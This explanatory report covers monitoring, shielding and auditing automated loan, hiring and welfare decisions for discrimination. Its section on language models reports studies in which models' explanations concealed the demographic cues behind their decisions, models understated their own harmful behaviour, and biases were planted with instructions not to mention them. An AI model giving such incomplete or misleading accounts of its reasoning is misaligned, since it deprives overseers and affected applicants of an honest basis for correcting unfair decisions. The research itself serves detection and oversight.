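Some critics think the problem would remain even with complete data. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) asks whose causal model should count, and which imagined world is similar enough to ours. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) argues that social facts make sex the category it is. If one of those facts is that people expect women to look after children, a test cannot switch a person's sex and keep the expectation fixed. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness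 and Recourse* (2024) offers an alternative, backtracking counterfactuals, which do not assume that a social category can change in isolation.

The criticism is weaker against a narrow test such as changing the name on a CV, because that test measures how a system reacts to the name, regardless of what sex or ethnicity really is. The criticism is much harder to answer when a test changes someone's income or work history.

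*FlipTest* (2019) avoids a causal model by using optimal transport, a way of matching one group to another with as little total change as possible. If income were the only feature, it would match a woman who earns more than 60% of women with a man who earns more than 60% of men. It then compares their decisions. The test needs only data and black-box access, but it assumes that people at the same rank are the right comparison. If men in the data earn more partly because they work longer hours, the matching removes that difference as well.

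### Comparing each case with earlier ones

A monitor can also compare real applicants with each other. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents Clemont, a tool that stores all past decisions and searches them whenever a new one arrives. It raises an alarm if a sufficiently similar application received a different decision, and lists all the conflicting cases for a person to examine.

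In the tests on decisions about people, two applications counted as similar if no single feature differed by more than a set amount. Each check took at most about five milliseconds on the three datasets (German credit, US census and COMPAS records). The share of decisions that caused an alarm on the three datasets was 0.0%, 0.1% and 1.8% for ordinary models from one earlier study, and 2.9%, 23.2% and 55.4% for those from another. A bank could not send half its decisions to staff, so it should measure this rate on old applications before it switches the monitor on.

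Clemont always applies its own definition correctly, but an alarm need not indicate discrimination. Any system with a cut-off treats some nearly identical people differently. If the bank refuses an applicant with 49 points and approves another with 50, the monitor may raise an alarm even though both are women. Gupta and colleagues point out that such pairs matter only if they turn up, but at a busy bank they soon will.

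The alarm can also come too late. If the bank refuses a woman in March and approves a similar man in April, the alarm goes off only when the bank approves the man. The reviewer can find the woman's case in the list of conflicting cases, but by then her refusal has been in effect for a month.

The hardest part is defining "similar". Including postcode in the definition hides discrimination by postcode, just as splitting a bank's selection rates by postcode does, but leaving out income means comparing people whom any lender would treat differently. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) adds that an application can represent a person inadequately. Two applicants with the same credit record are not in the same position if one record contains an error.

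The dispute about causes also arises here. Situation testing, an older method, takes a person who complains of discrimination, finds the most similar people inside and outside the protected group, and compares how often each set got the favourable decision. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) gives the example of a woman with a salary of 35,000 and a balance of 7,048 whom a bank refused a loan. Ordinary situation testing would compare her with men who have similar figures. The paper's method instead estimates what her figures would have been as a man, 50,796 and 13,852, and compares her with men whose figures are close to those. Someone who thinks the bank need not account for women's lower pay will prefer the ordinary comparison.

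In a later paper with the same title, Alvarez (2025) extends the method to several characteristics at once and finds that testing for each one separately misses intersectional discrimination. Separate alerts on selection rates also miss it.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

An abstaining classifier is a model that can decline to decide. Most abstain when they are uncertain, which makes the remaining decisions more accurate but not necessarily fairer. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called IFAC that also abstains when a decision looks unfair.

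IFAC first searches past predictions for subgroups that do unusually badly. In a loan system, it might find that the model refuses 90% of women from B with a master's degree but only 40% of other people with the same degree. If a new decision falls into such a subgroup, IFAC runs a situation test. It takes the applicant's ten nearest neighbours in the best-treated group and ten from outside it, and compares how often each ten had the favourable outcome. A difference of more than 30 percentage points marks the decision as unfair. The model's confidence then determines what happens next:

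| | Model is confident | Model is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Decision looks fair | Keep it | Send it to a person |
| Decision looks unfair | Send it to a person | Reverse it automatically |

The automatic reversal is the most questionable part. Lenders and colleagues reason that a prediction that is both unfair and uncertain is probably wrong. But ten neighbours from each group is a very small sample. If a fair system approves half of similar applicants at random, the approval rate among the favoured ten will be more than 30 percentage points higher about 6% of the time by chance. Reversing a refusal partly because of the applicant's group could itself be discrimination. A bank would be safer sending these cases to a person too.

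The researchers tested IFAC on predictions of high income and of reoffending, and let it leave up to about a fifth of cases undecided. At a bank that makes 200 loan decisions a week, staff would then decide up to about 40. With a random forest model, accuracy on the income data was 78% when the model decided every case, 83% when it abstained only because of uncertainty, and 80% with IFAC.

IFAC was somewhat less accurate but spread its errors more evenly across groups. When the model abstained only because it was uncertain, it missed a smaller share of high earners among white men but a larger share in other groups. The largest gap, between white men and Black women, reached 40 percentage points. IFAC reduced the largest gap to 20 points. The improvement on the reoffending data was smaller. These figures cover only the cases that the system decided itself, so the fairness of the whole process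 also depends on the reviewers who decide the rest.

Two of the flagged cases show what a reviewer can add. In both, the model predicted a low income for a Black woman in her thirties who worked in management, while most of the similar white men had high incomes. In one case, many of those men had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer might let the prediction stand. In the other, the men matched the woman on education and hours, so a reviewer would have good reason to overturn the prediction. The researchers did not test how real reviewers would use the explanations.

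### Asking a language model about its own bias

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that an operator cannot detect bias in a language model's hiring decisions by reading its explanations. They gave models real CVs from IT workers, with names that signalled race and sex, and asked whether to interview each candidate. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open ones. Every prompt contained an instruction against bias.

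With a simple prompt, the models treated the groups almost alike. The researchers then added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. An operator who tested only the simple prompt would have missed these differences.

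Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for keywords and also had GPT-4o read them, and neither method found any reference to race or sex. They then examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning did not acknowledge the signal in any of them. A second model that reads the explanations cannot detect a factor that they leave out.

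Removing names did not solve the problem either, because the models also responded to colleges with mostly Black or mostly white students. Editing the open models' internal representations of race and sex narrowed the gaps to below 2.5 points. However, this slightly reduced some models' general ability, and it requires access that customers of a commercial model usually lack.

Asking a model to predict its own behaviour works no better. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 to predict their own behaviour in nine tests, then compared the predictions with what the models did. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model predicted perfectly which situations would bring out the behaviour, and 0 would mean that its predictions were useless. The average correlation was 0.04, and on a test of demographic discrimination it was −0.11.

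When the models saw the exact questions from the discrimination test, the correlation rose to 0.26. But it was also 0.26 when they answered for "capable AI agents in general", so they were probably drawing on general knowledge about AI. They also understated harmful behaviour when asked about themselves. A separate model that read the same records of past behaviour predicted better across the tests, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.19. On discrimination, though, its correlation was only −0.04, so using a separate model in this way would not help a bank much.

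Running the model again without the sensitive information is more useful. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) introduces 65 scenarios about decisions such as loans and promotions. It compares each model's answer when the text states the person's race and gender with its answer when the text leaves them out. The table gives the average distance between the two answers in log-odds. A change of 1.34 log-odds would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 79%.

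| Instruction to the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the models further from the answers they gave without the information, but also partly reduced the average advantage of some groups over others. An alert on selection rates could therefore show an improvement while individual decisions moved further from those answers.

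Christian and Mazor then let the models send an edited version of the case to a fresh copy of themselves. This brought decisions closer to the blind ones, but the models did not use the option reliably. They used it in 24% to 30% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and almost never when told not to discriminate. Under the first instruction, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of the versions it edited. Sometimes a model overrode the blind answer after seeing it. The operator's own software should therefore do the editing and the second run, and flag any case where the answers differ. As with any flip test, the blind copy may still reveal race if it includes the applicant's college.

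### Finding biases that nobody listed

A flip test can only change features that somebody has thought of. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for others, using only black-box access:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests features that might affect the decision.
2. For each feature, it writes two versions of many applications, one that emphasises the feature and one that removes or reverses it.
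3. The model under test decides both versions, and the software counts how often the decision changes in each direction.
4. A statistical test, made stricter because there are many features, checks whether one direction dominates.
5. Another language model reads the explanations where the decision changed. The software drops the feature if more than 30% of them cite it as a reason.

The remaining features affect the model's decisions but rarely appear in its output. The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In the loan task, five models favoured women by about 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. Three favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points, and two favoured formal writing. A human auditor might not have thought to test for English proficiency or formal writing, and language proficiency can easily be a proxy for national origin.

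Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the explanations where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as acceptable in the other. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details much more often than the other models, so stated reasoning may be more informative for some models than for others.

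To test the method, researchers instructed a model to favour or penalise certain features without mentioning them. The software found 85% of these planted biases and always got the direction right. It missed the rest because the model that read the explanations mistook ordinary financial reasoning for a mention of the feature. In a separate comparison, that model's readings matched human judgements 84% of the time.

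The search still depends on which features a language model suggests. Rewriting an application can also change more than the intended feature, and a quality check rejected 42% of the suggested features for this reason. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their results as candidates for an audit, since a feature such as formal writing may be a legitimate criterion in some jobs. The search takes too many queries to run on every applicant, but an operator could run it before launch and after each update, and add the features it finds to those that the live flip test changes.

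### Harms that appear only in aggregate

A single-decision flag works best when a characteristic that the test can change determines the outcome. It can catch the first such case, long before a group monitor has enough data. It can also catch biases in opposite directions that cancel out in the selection rates.

Small random biases are much harder to detect in a single case. Cano and colleagues represent decisions as tosses of a coin whose bias may change, and distinguish the average result from the bias of the current coin. An ordinary monitor records only one decision per applicant. If a language model approves an applicant 60% of the time as a member of A and 45% of the time as a member of B, a single refusal would not be unusual for either group. A flip test can repeat the decision, but the bank would need more than 80 runs of each version to reduce the margin of error to 15 points. Over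 thousands of applicants, the same bias would be obvious from the selection rates.

Other harms don't depend on the characteristic once the application reaches the system. If the bank's model is less accurate for B, it may refuse a good borrower from B for reasons that look sound in the file. Changing the applicant's ethnicity doesn't change the score, and only repayment records for the whole group can reveal the problem. The same is true of the US health system that used medical costs as a stand-in for illness. And if the bank advertises its loans mainly to A, people who never saw the advertisement don't apply, so there are no applications from them to rerun.

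Flags can miss most of the harm even when it involves an application. In the census test, Barach reversed every flagged decision, and the ratio of women's selection rate to men's rose from 0.078 to 0.449, a large improvement but still far below the four-fifths ratio of 0.8. The remaining gap was partly due to education and working hours, which the test had treated as legitimate and left unchanged.

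## Acting on an alert

An alert prevents harm only if somebody responds to it, and staff can respond to only a limited number. An operator therefore has to decide how many alerts it can handle, what to do about each kind, and who can switch the system off.

### How many flags are right

Suppose a bank makes 10,000 loan decisions, 100 of which are discriminatory. Its alert function catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900. That gives 80 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only 14% of the flags are correct. False flags outnumber correct ones because there are 99 acceptable decisions for every discriminatory one.

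In general, let p be the share of decisions that are discriminatory, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of acceptable decisions that it wrongly flags. Then

share of flags that are right = s × p / [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

The bank can raise the threshold for an alert, for example by flagging a decision only if changing the applicant's sex moves the score by ten points instead of five. The table adds two higher thresholds with invented error rates, and each review is assumed to take 20 minutes.

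| Flagging bar | Correct flags | False flags | Share right | Discriminatory decisions missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 80%, wrongly flags 5%) | 80 | 495 | 14% | 20 | 192 hours |
| Medium (60%, 1%) | 60 | 99 | 38% | 40 | 53 hours |
| High (40%, 0.2%) | 40 | 20 | 67% | 60 | 20 hours |

Lowering the bar from high to medium finds 20 more discriminatory decisions but takes 99 more reviews, or about five for each person helped. Lowering it from medium to low finds another 20 but takes 416 more reviews, about seven hours of work per person helped. That might be worth it for a mortgage, but probably not for a missed advertisement.

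The share of flags that are correct also falls when the system improves. If the bank repairs its model and only 10 of the next 10,000 decisions are discriminatory, the low bar produces 8 correct flags and about 500 false ones. When fewer than 2% of flags are correct, staff will probably start dismissing them unread, so the bank should reconsider the bar after every repair.

A real bank doesn't know these error rates in advance. It can review a sample of flags to estimate how many are right, but missed cases are harder to count. At the low bar, only 20 of the 9,425 unflagged decisions are discriminatory, so a random check of 500 would find about one. It is more practical for the bank to deliberately alter some decisions in a test file and count how many of those the detector flags.

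### Choosing a response

An alert about a whole group creates less work because it calls for one investigation instead of hundreds of reviews, but the response matters more. The table lists the possible responses from mildest to most severe.

| Response | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate while the system runs | The gap is small, or bad data may explain it | Any harm continues |
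| Send cases to a person | The doubt concerns particular decisions | Reviewers are slow and have biases of their own |
| Correct decisions automatically | Decisions come too fast for people to review | The correction may itself discriminate |
| Suspend the system | The gap is large and nobody can explain it | The replacement may be no fairer |
| Reopen past decisions | The operator has confirmed a fault | Some harm is past repair |

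The bank can begin its investigation with quick checks. It can look for duplicate applications and missing group labels, then see whether the gap opened when it installed a new model version or when a supplier changed its files. If these checks don't explain the gap, the bank can compare current applicants' incomes with those of applicants in earlier months and rerun old applications through the new model.

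These checks need a deadline. In the loan example, the bank decides on 100 applicants from group B each week and approves 45 of them. At group A's rate it would approve 60, so 60 people could miss out on loans during a four-week investigation. In the meantime, the bank could have staff review all 95 weekly refusals across both groups before they take effect.

To reopen past decisions, the bank can run all 950 refused applications, 400 from group A and 550 from group B, through the repaired model and write to everyone it would now approve. The bank doesn't have to work out which of B's applicants it wronged. This method treats both groups alike and works even if the bank has deleted its group labels. The bank needs to have kept the applications, though, and the method can't compensate someone who has since lost the house they wanted to buy.

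### Fairness shields

A fairness shield is a program that changes some of a decision system's outputs so that the gap between groups stays within a tolerance. Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) designed several in *Fairness Shields*. For each applicant, the shield receives their group, the recommended decision and a penalty for changing it. The penalty can be higher for clear cases than for borderline ones. The shield then makes the final decision.

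It chooses by working backwards from the end of a fixed period. A final set of counts within the tolerance has a cost of zero, and one outside it has an infinite cost, so the shield avoids any path that leads there. Before that, if V(n) is the lowest expected cost still to come when the running counts are n,

V(n) = average over possible next applicants of min[ V(n if the decision stands), c + V(n if the shield changes it) ]

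where c is the cost of the change. Only the counts matter, whatever order the applicants came in, so computing a shield for 100 decisions under demographic parity took about a second.

Suppose the tolerance is 10 points, the bank has approved 6 of 10 applicants from A and 4 of 8 from B, and the last two applicants both come from B. At least one of them must get a loan to keep the gap within the tolerance. The model refuses the first, a borderline case whose refusal costs 1 to reverse. If the shield lets this refusal stand, it must approve the last applicant whatever the model recommends. There is a 55% chance that the model will refuse that person too, and reversing a refusal costs 2 on average, so waiting has an expected cost of 1.1. The shield therefore approves the borderline applicant now. It would wait if reversing this refusal cost 3.

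Cano and colleagues tested shields on census, bank marketing, COMPAS and German credit data, with tolerances from 5 to 20 points. Without a shield, the models exceeded the tolerance at the end of the period in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity, which compares only true positive rates. With a shield, they never exceeded it. The shield guarantees this even if its forecast of future applicants is wrong, although it may then change more decisions than necessary. Shields reduced accuracy more when the tolerance was tighter and less when the underlying model was already fair.

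Decisions can be fair in every period and still be unfair overall. Suppose a bank approves 80% of both groups in spring, when 90 applicants come from group A and 10 from group B, and 20% of both in summer, when the numbers are reversed. Neither season has a gap, but over both seasons the bank approves 74 of 100 applicants from A and 26 of 100 from B, which is another case of Simpson's paradox. Cano and colleagues' best design recalculates the shield at the start of each period, taking past decisions into account, and it met the demographic parity requirement in every test. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) also distinguishes a limit that applies throughout from a tighter one for the long run, set at 15 and 7.5 points in its experiments.

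The equal opportunity results would be difficult to reproduce at a bank because the shield needs every applicant's true outcome after the decision. The test datasets include these outcomes, but a bank has none for the people it refused.

Shields also work badly when they are used late to correct bias that has already built up. In a later paper, Cano and colleagues show that one more decision can move an average over t decisions by at most 1/t. If the bank has already approved 450 of 1,000 applicants from B and wants to reach a 50% approval rate within the next 200, it must approve 150 of them, or 75%, which is well above A's 60%. Later applicants from B would benefit from a correction for harm done to earlier ones.

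The main legal objection is that a shield can change a decision because of a person's group, which is very close to the definition of direct discrimination. An applicant from A whom the shield refused could point to the model's recommendation to approve. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to alter the results of employment tests by race or sex, even to help a disadvantaged group. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men in posts where women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule that let reasons specific to a male candidate override the preference. A shield whose only inputs are a group, a recommendation and a cost can't take such reasons into account.

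Changing the model for all future applicants would usually be safer for an operator. The operator could still run a shield without letting it decide anything, and count how many decisions it would have changed. If that number keeps rising, the model needs repair.

### Whether human reviewers correct discrimination

Sending cases to a person avoids automatic correction by group, and European law relies on it heavily. *Better Together*, an article on the EU AI Act, describes countering AI bias as one of the purposes of human oversight. The largest direct test of this comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, ran it in three stages in 2023:

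1. They recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants". Each added up numbers for five minutes, as a test of work performance, and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money.
2. They trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left both characteristics out.
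3. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed.

The researchers warned the professionals in the generic group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, but these professionals still followed their model as often as those with the fair model followed theirs.

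Without a model, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair model removed the bias against men but not the bias against Italians. With the generic model, the professionals discriminated against women instead of men, and still against Italians. Yet they picked the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, even when the grades were far apart. A model can therefore shift outcomes against a group even when reviewers often ignore its advice.

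The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, they saw themselves as representing their employer and put the company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this conclusion for general warnings. It did not test a flag on an individual case showing the reviewer how the decision changes with the applicant's sex, which might work better. The sums were also small, and nobody faced a complaint for choosing wrongly. Still, a bank that sends flagged cases to staff with only a label such as "possible bias" has little reason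 to expect the label to help much.

A better design would have the reviewer judge the application before seeing the model's recommendation, and then give a reason for the final decision. The alert function should also monitor reviewers' decisions, because they can create a gap between groups that doesn't appear in the model's output. Suppose a model approves 100 of 200 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and staff review 40 refusals from each. If they overturn 20 refusals for A and 8 for B, the final approval rates are 60% and 54%.

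### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model shows that an operator can test carefully, correct the problems it finds and still get unexpected results in live use. The city began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019. That year, it emerged that the national government had wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud with the help of an algorithm. The scandal affected nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over it in 2021.

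In Amsterdam, a caseworker looked through each welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to replace this first review by the caseworker. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors among them and save €2.4 million a year.

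The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city's chosen fairness measure was the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because a needless investigation was the harm it most wanted to spread evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results under this and other measures:

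| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure the model was harder on Dutch applicants, and by the others on everyone else.

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag applicants without Dutch citizenship than those with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag those with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Unusually, the city ran the same test on its caseworkers and found that they erred in the opposite direction, against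 women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training records. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and they did the reverse among the other cases. The nationality gap almost disappeared, but the gap in the share of wrong flags grew. The gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, also grew.

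The Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, persuaded the city to drop some variables, but in March 2022 it called for the experiment to stop. It argued that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model corrected for nationality could still discriminate against migrant women. The city went ahead and listed equal treatment among the advantages of the new approach in its Dutch Algorithm Register entry.

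In the 2023 live pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than non-Dutch nationals. The model also sent more people to investigators than before, without finding a noticeably larger share of real problems.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the flagging threshold was too low, which fits the rarity of cases that deserve investigation. Such cases made up more than half of the training data, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of ordinary applicants. Raising the threshold would have been easy. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, the 2.2-point gap would have a margin of error of about 3 points.

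In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted to test it for about another year.

Stopping was defensible, since the model had failed on both fairness and accuracy. But the city went back to caseworkers it had found to be biased in its own tests, and it repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. It is also unclear whether the pilot could have shown which was worse, the model or the caseworkers. Pulitzer Center's article says a person reviewed the same applications alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers, which ruled out a comparison. An operator that may have to suspend a system should keep measuring the process it would fall back on.

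### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act gives providers and deployers separate duties, and a bank that develops and uses its own loan model is both. These are the duties closest to alerts, with the dates for high-risk uses such as lending, hiring and welfare:

| Article | Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it logs events automatically | 2 December 2027 |
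| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can oversee, override and stop it | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | Deployer | Appoint competent overseers, monitor use, keep logs for at least six months, and suspend use if the system poses a risk | 2 December 2027 |
| 72 | Provider | Monitor the system after release under a written plan | 2 August 2026 |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities | 2 August 2026 |

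The first three dates reflect the Digital Omnibus's postponement, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) calls the most significant change for most businesses. The amending text in the Official Journal of the European Union does not list Articles 72 and 73 among the postponed provisions, so formally they already apply in December 2026. Their practical effect is doubtful because the rules that define a high-risk system are postponed. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plan.

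Systems already in use get more time. If a bank puts its loan model into service before December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only if the bank later makes significant changes to the model's design. It is unclear whether monthly retraining counts as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities, as Smart Check was, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

Under Article 73, a serious incident includes a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, which covers unlawful discrimination. The provider must report it within 15 days of becoming aware of it. But an operator that never finishes investigating an alert may never become aware of a breach, so the Commission should specify how long an alert can stay unresolved before it counts as reportable.

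None of these articles expressly requires an alert that compares groups. Baumeister and colleagues present their monitor as a way to provide the human oversight the Act requires, and it would help with that. But an operator could probably meet the logging duty with records that contain no group labels, which would make comparing groups impossible.

### The operator's incentive to ignore its own alert

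Every alert creates work for the operator and a record that a claimant's lawyer could later ask for, so operators are often more comfortable not measuring bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French benefits agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias.

An operator can weaken an alert without switching it off. Raising the tolerance from 10 points to 16 would silence the alert on the loan system's 15-point gap. Adding postcode as a conditioning variable might do the same. Restarting the betting test after each monthly retraining is a subtler way to weaken the alert, because the test needs about 1,450 pairs of applicants to establish that this gap exceeds 10 points and the bank gets only about 430 a month. Each of these changes could have an innocent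 technical reason, which makes them hard to challenge afterwards.

The simplest safeguard is to fix the measure, tolerance and time window before launch, and to record every later change, with its date, author and reason, in a log that nobody can edit. Alerts should go to someone outside the team that owns the system, such as a compliance officer who reports to the board. If nobody resolves an alert within, say, 30 days, the system could stop issuing refusals that no human has reviewed. The operator could then no longer ignore an alert and keep the system running normally.

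A stronger option is to give someone other than the operator control of the alerts. Cano and colleagues describe their shields as trusted third-party mechanisms, and monitors can play the same role. A regulator could receive the alerts directly, provided it has the legal power to obtain the data. Operators will object that this punishes those who measure. Regulators could respond by requiring measurement for high-risk uses and reducing penalties for operators that report a gap and repair it promptly. People who were refused should still be able to claim compensation when penalties are reduced.

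## Auditing a system by sending it test cases

An alert function needs the bank's stream of decisions, which an outside auditor rarely has. But if the auditor can submit applications and see the answers, it can test the loan system directly. The basic audit has six steps:

1. Choose the population that the result should describe, such as everyone who applied to the bank last year.
2. Draw an audit set of applications from that population, with a group label on each.
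3. Send each application to the system and record the decision.
4. Calculate the gap between the groups and its margin of error.
5. Compare the range of plausible gaps with the tolerance.
6. Return "pass" if the whole range lies within the tolerance, "fail" if the whole range lies beyond it, and "undecided" otherwise.

Suppose the auditor sends 1,000 applications from each group and finds a 15-point gap. The margin of error is about 4 points, so the true gap is probably between 11 and 19. The system fails if the tolerance is 10 points and passes if it is 20. If the tolerance is 15, the audit is inconclusive. An auditor who ignored the margin of error would always reach a verdict, but a system whose true gap equaled the tolerance would fail about half its audits by chance.

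The first two steps are often the hardest. An auditor working without the operator's cooperation is unlikely to know the distribution of the training data, as *P2NIA* (2025) points out, and has to assemble their own limited set of queries. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) explains that this set has to be large and representative but seldom is, because real applications contain sensitive data, public datasets may not resemble the people who apply, and every query to a commercial model costs money.

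They demonstrated the problem with 20 simulated auditors, who each used their own collection of online comments to test a language model that flags toxic comments. When the collections were alike, 90% of the auditors' estimates of the gap fell within a range of 14 percentage points. When the collections differed greatly, the range was 181 points out of a possible 200, and many auditors found a gap in the wrong direction. None could have noticed this from their own data. Adding up everyone's counts before calculating the rates gives the same answer as a single audit of all the comments, but averaging the 20 gaps would not have solved the problem.

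### How many cases an audit needs

If a and b are the selection rates of the two groups, the number of cases needed for a given margin at 95% confidence is

cases per group = 1.96² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / margin²

For the loan system and a margin of 5 points, this is 3.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0025, or about 750.

| Margin of error | Cases per group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 190 |
| 5 points | 750 |
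| 2 points | 4,700 |
| 1 point | 18,700 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. The auditor doesn't know the selection rates beforehand but can assume 50% for both groups, which gives the most cases the audit could need, about 770 for a 5-point margin.

The margin an auditor needs depends on how close the gap is to the tolerance. With a tolerance of 14 points, the auditor would need a margin of about 1 point to fail the loan system, which requires about 18,700 cases per group. With a tolerance of 10 points, an audit with 750 cases per group will be undecided about half the time, because the estimated gap will come out below 15 points. To fail the system in 80% of audits at the same tolerance, the auditor needs about 1,530 cases per group.

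Random sampling requires many applications when one group is small. If only 2% of applicants belong to B, the auditor has to draw about 37,500 applications to get 750 from B, and nearly all the rest come from A. If the auditor knows which group each applicant belongs to, drawing 750 from each group separately takes far fewer applications.

### Getting by with fewer queries

Drawing a set number of cases from each part of the population is called stratified sampling. It can also save queries within a group. Suppose half the applicants in each group have low incomes and half have high incomes, with these approval rates:

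| | Low income | High income | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved from A | 25% | 95% | 60% |
| Approved from B | 10% | 80% | 45% |

A random sample might contain too many high-income applicants from A, which would exaggerate the gap. Drawing equal numbers from each income band prevents this, and a 5-point margin then takes about 370 cases per group instead of 750. But the proportions have to match the incomes of the real applicants. If 70% of B's real applicants have low incomes, the bank approves only 31% of B and the true gap is 29 points. An auditor who assumed an even split would still report a gap of 15 points.

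An auditor can get by with far fewer queries by using each answer to choose the next one. Suppose the auditor knows that the bank approves everyone whose credit score is above some cut-off between 0 and 100, and knows how scores are distributed in each group. The auditor submits an application with a score of 50. If the bank refuses it, the cut-off must be higher, so the auditor tries 75, and continues halving the remaining range. Seven queries locate the cut-off to within one point, and the auditor can then calculate both groups' selection rates without testing hundreds of applicants.

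The general version, by Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, assumes that the auditor knows what type of model the company uses and what the population looks like:

1. Consider every model of that type that agrees with the answers so far.
2. Find the largest and the smallest gap that any of these models would produce.
3. If the two differ by no more than twice the permitted error, stop and report the midpoint.
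4. Otherwise, send the application that will leave the fewest further queries in the worst case, and return to step 1.

Calculating the best query exactly would take far too long for most models, so Yan and Zhang also give a faster randomised version. The savings from either version depend on the model. When a model adds up weighted features and those features follow bell curves, the number of queries grows roughly with the number of features or with 1/error², whichever is smaller. For an error of 5 percentage points, 1/error² is 400, so an auditor could save many queries on a points table with ten features but none on a model with thousands. Yan and Zhang also prove that, for sufficiently complex types of model, no choice of queries does much better than random sampling in some cases.

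A language model is too complex for anyone to consider every possible version of it. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, use small language models as stand-ins. They train two stand-ins to agree with the audited model's answers so far, one showing the largest possible gap between groups and the other the smallest. They then query the audited model on the cases where the two stand-ins disagree most. They measured the gap as the difference between groups in how reliably the model scores a positive case above a negative one.

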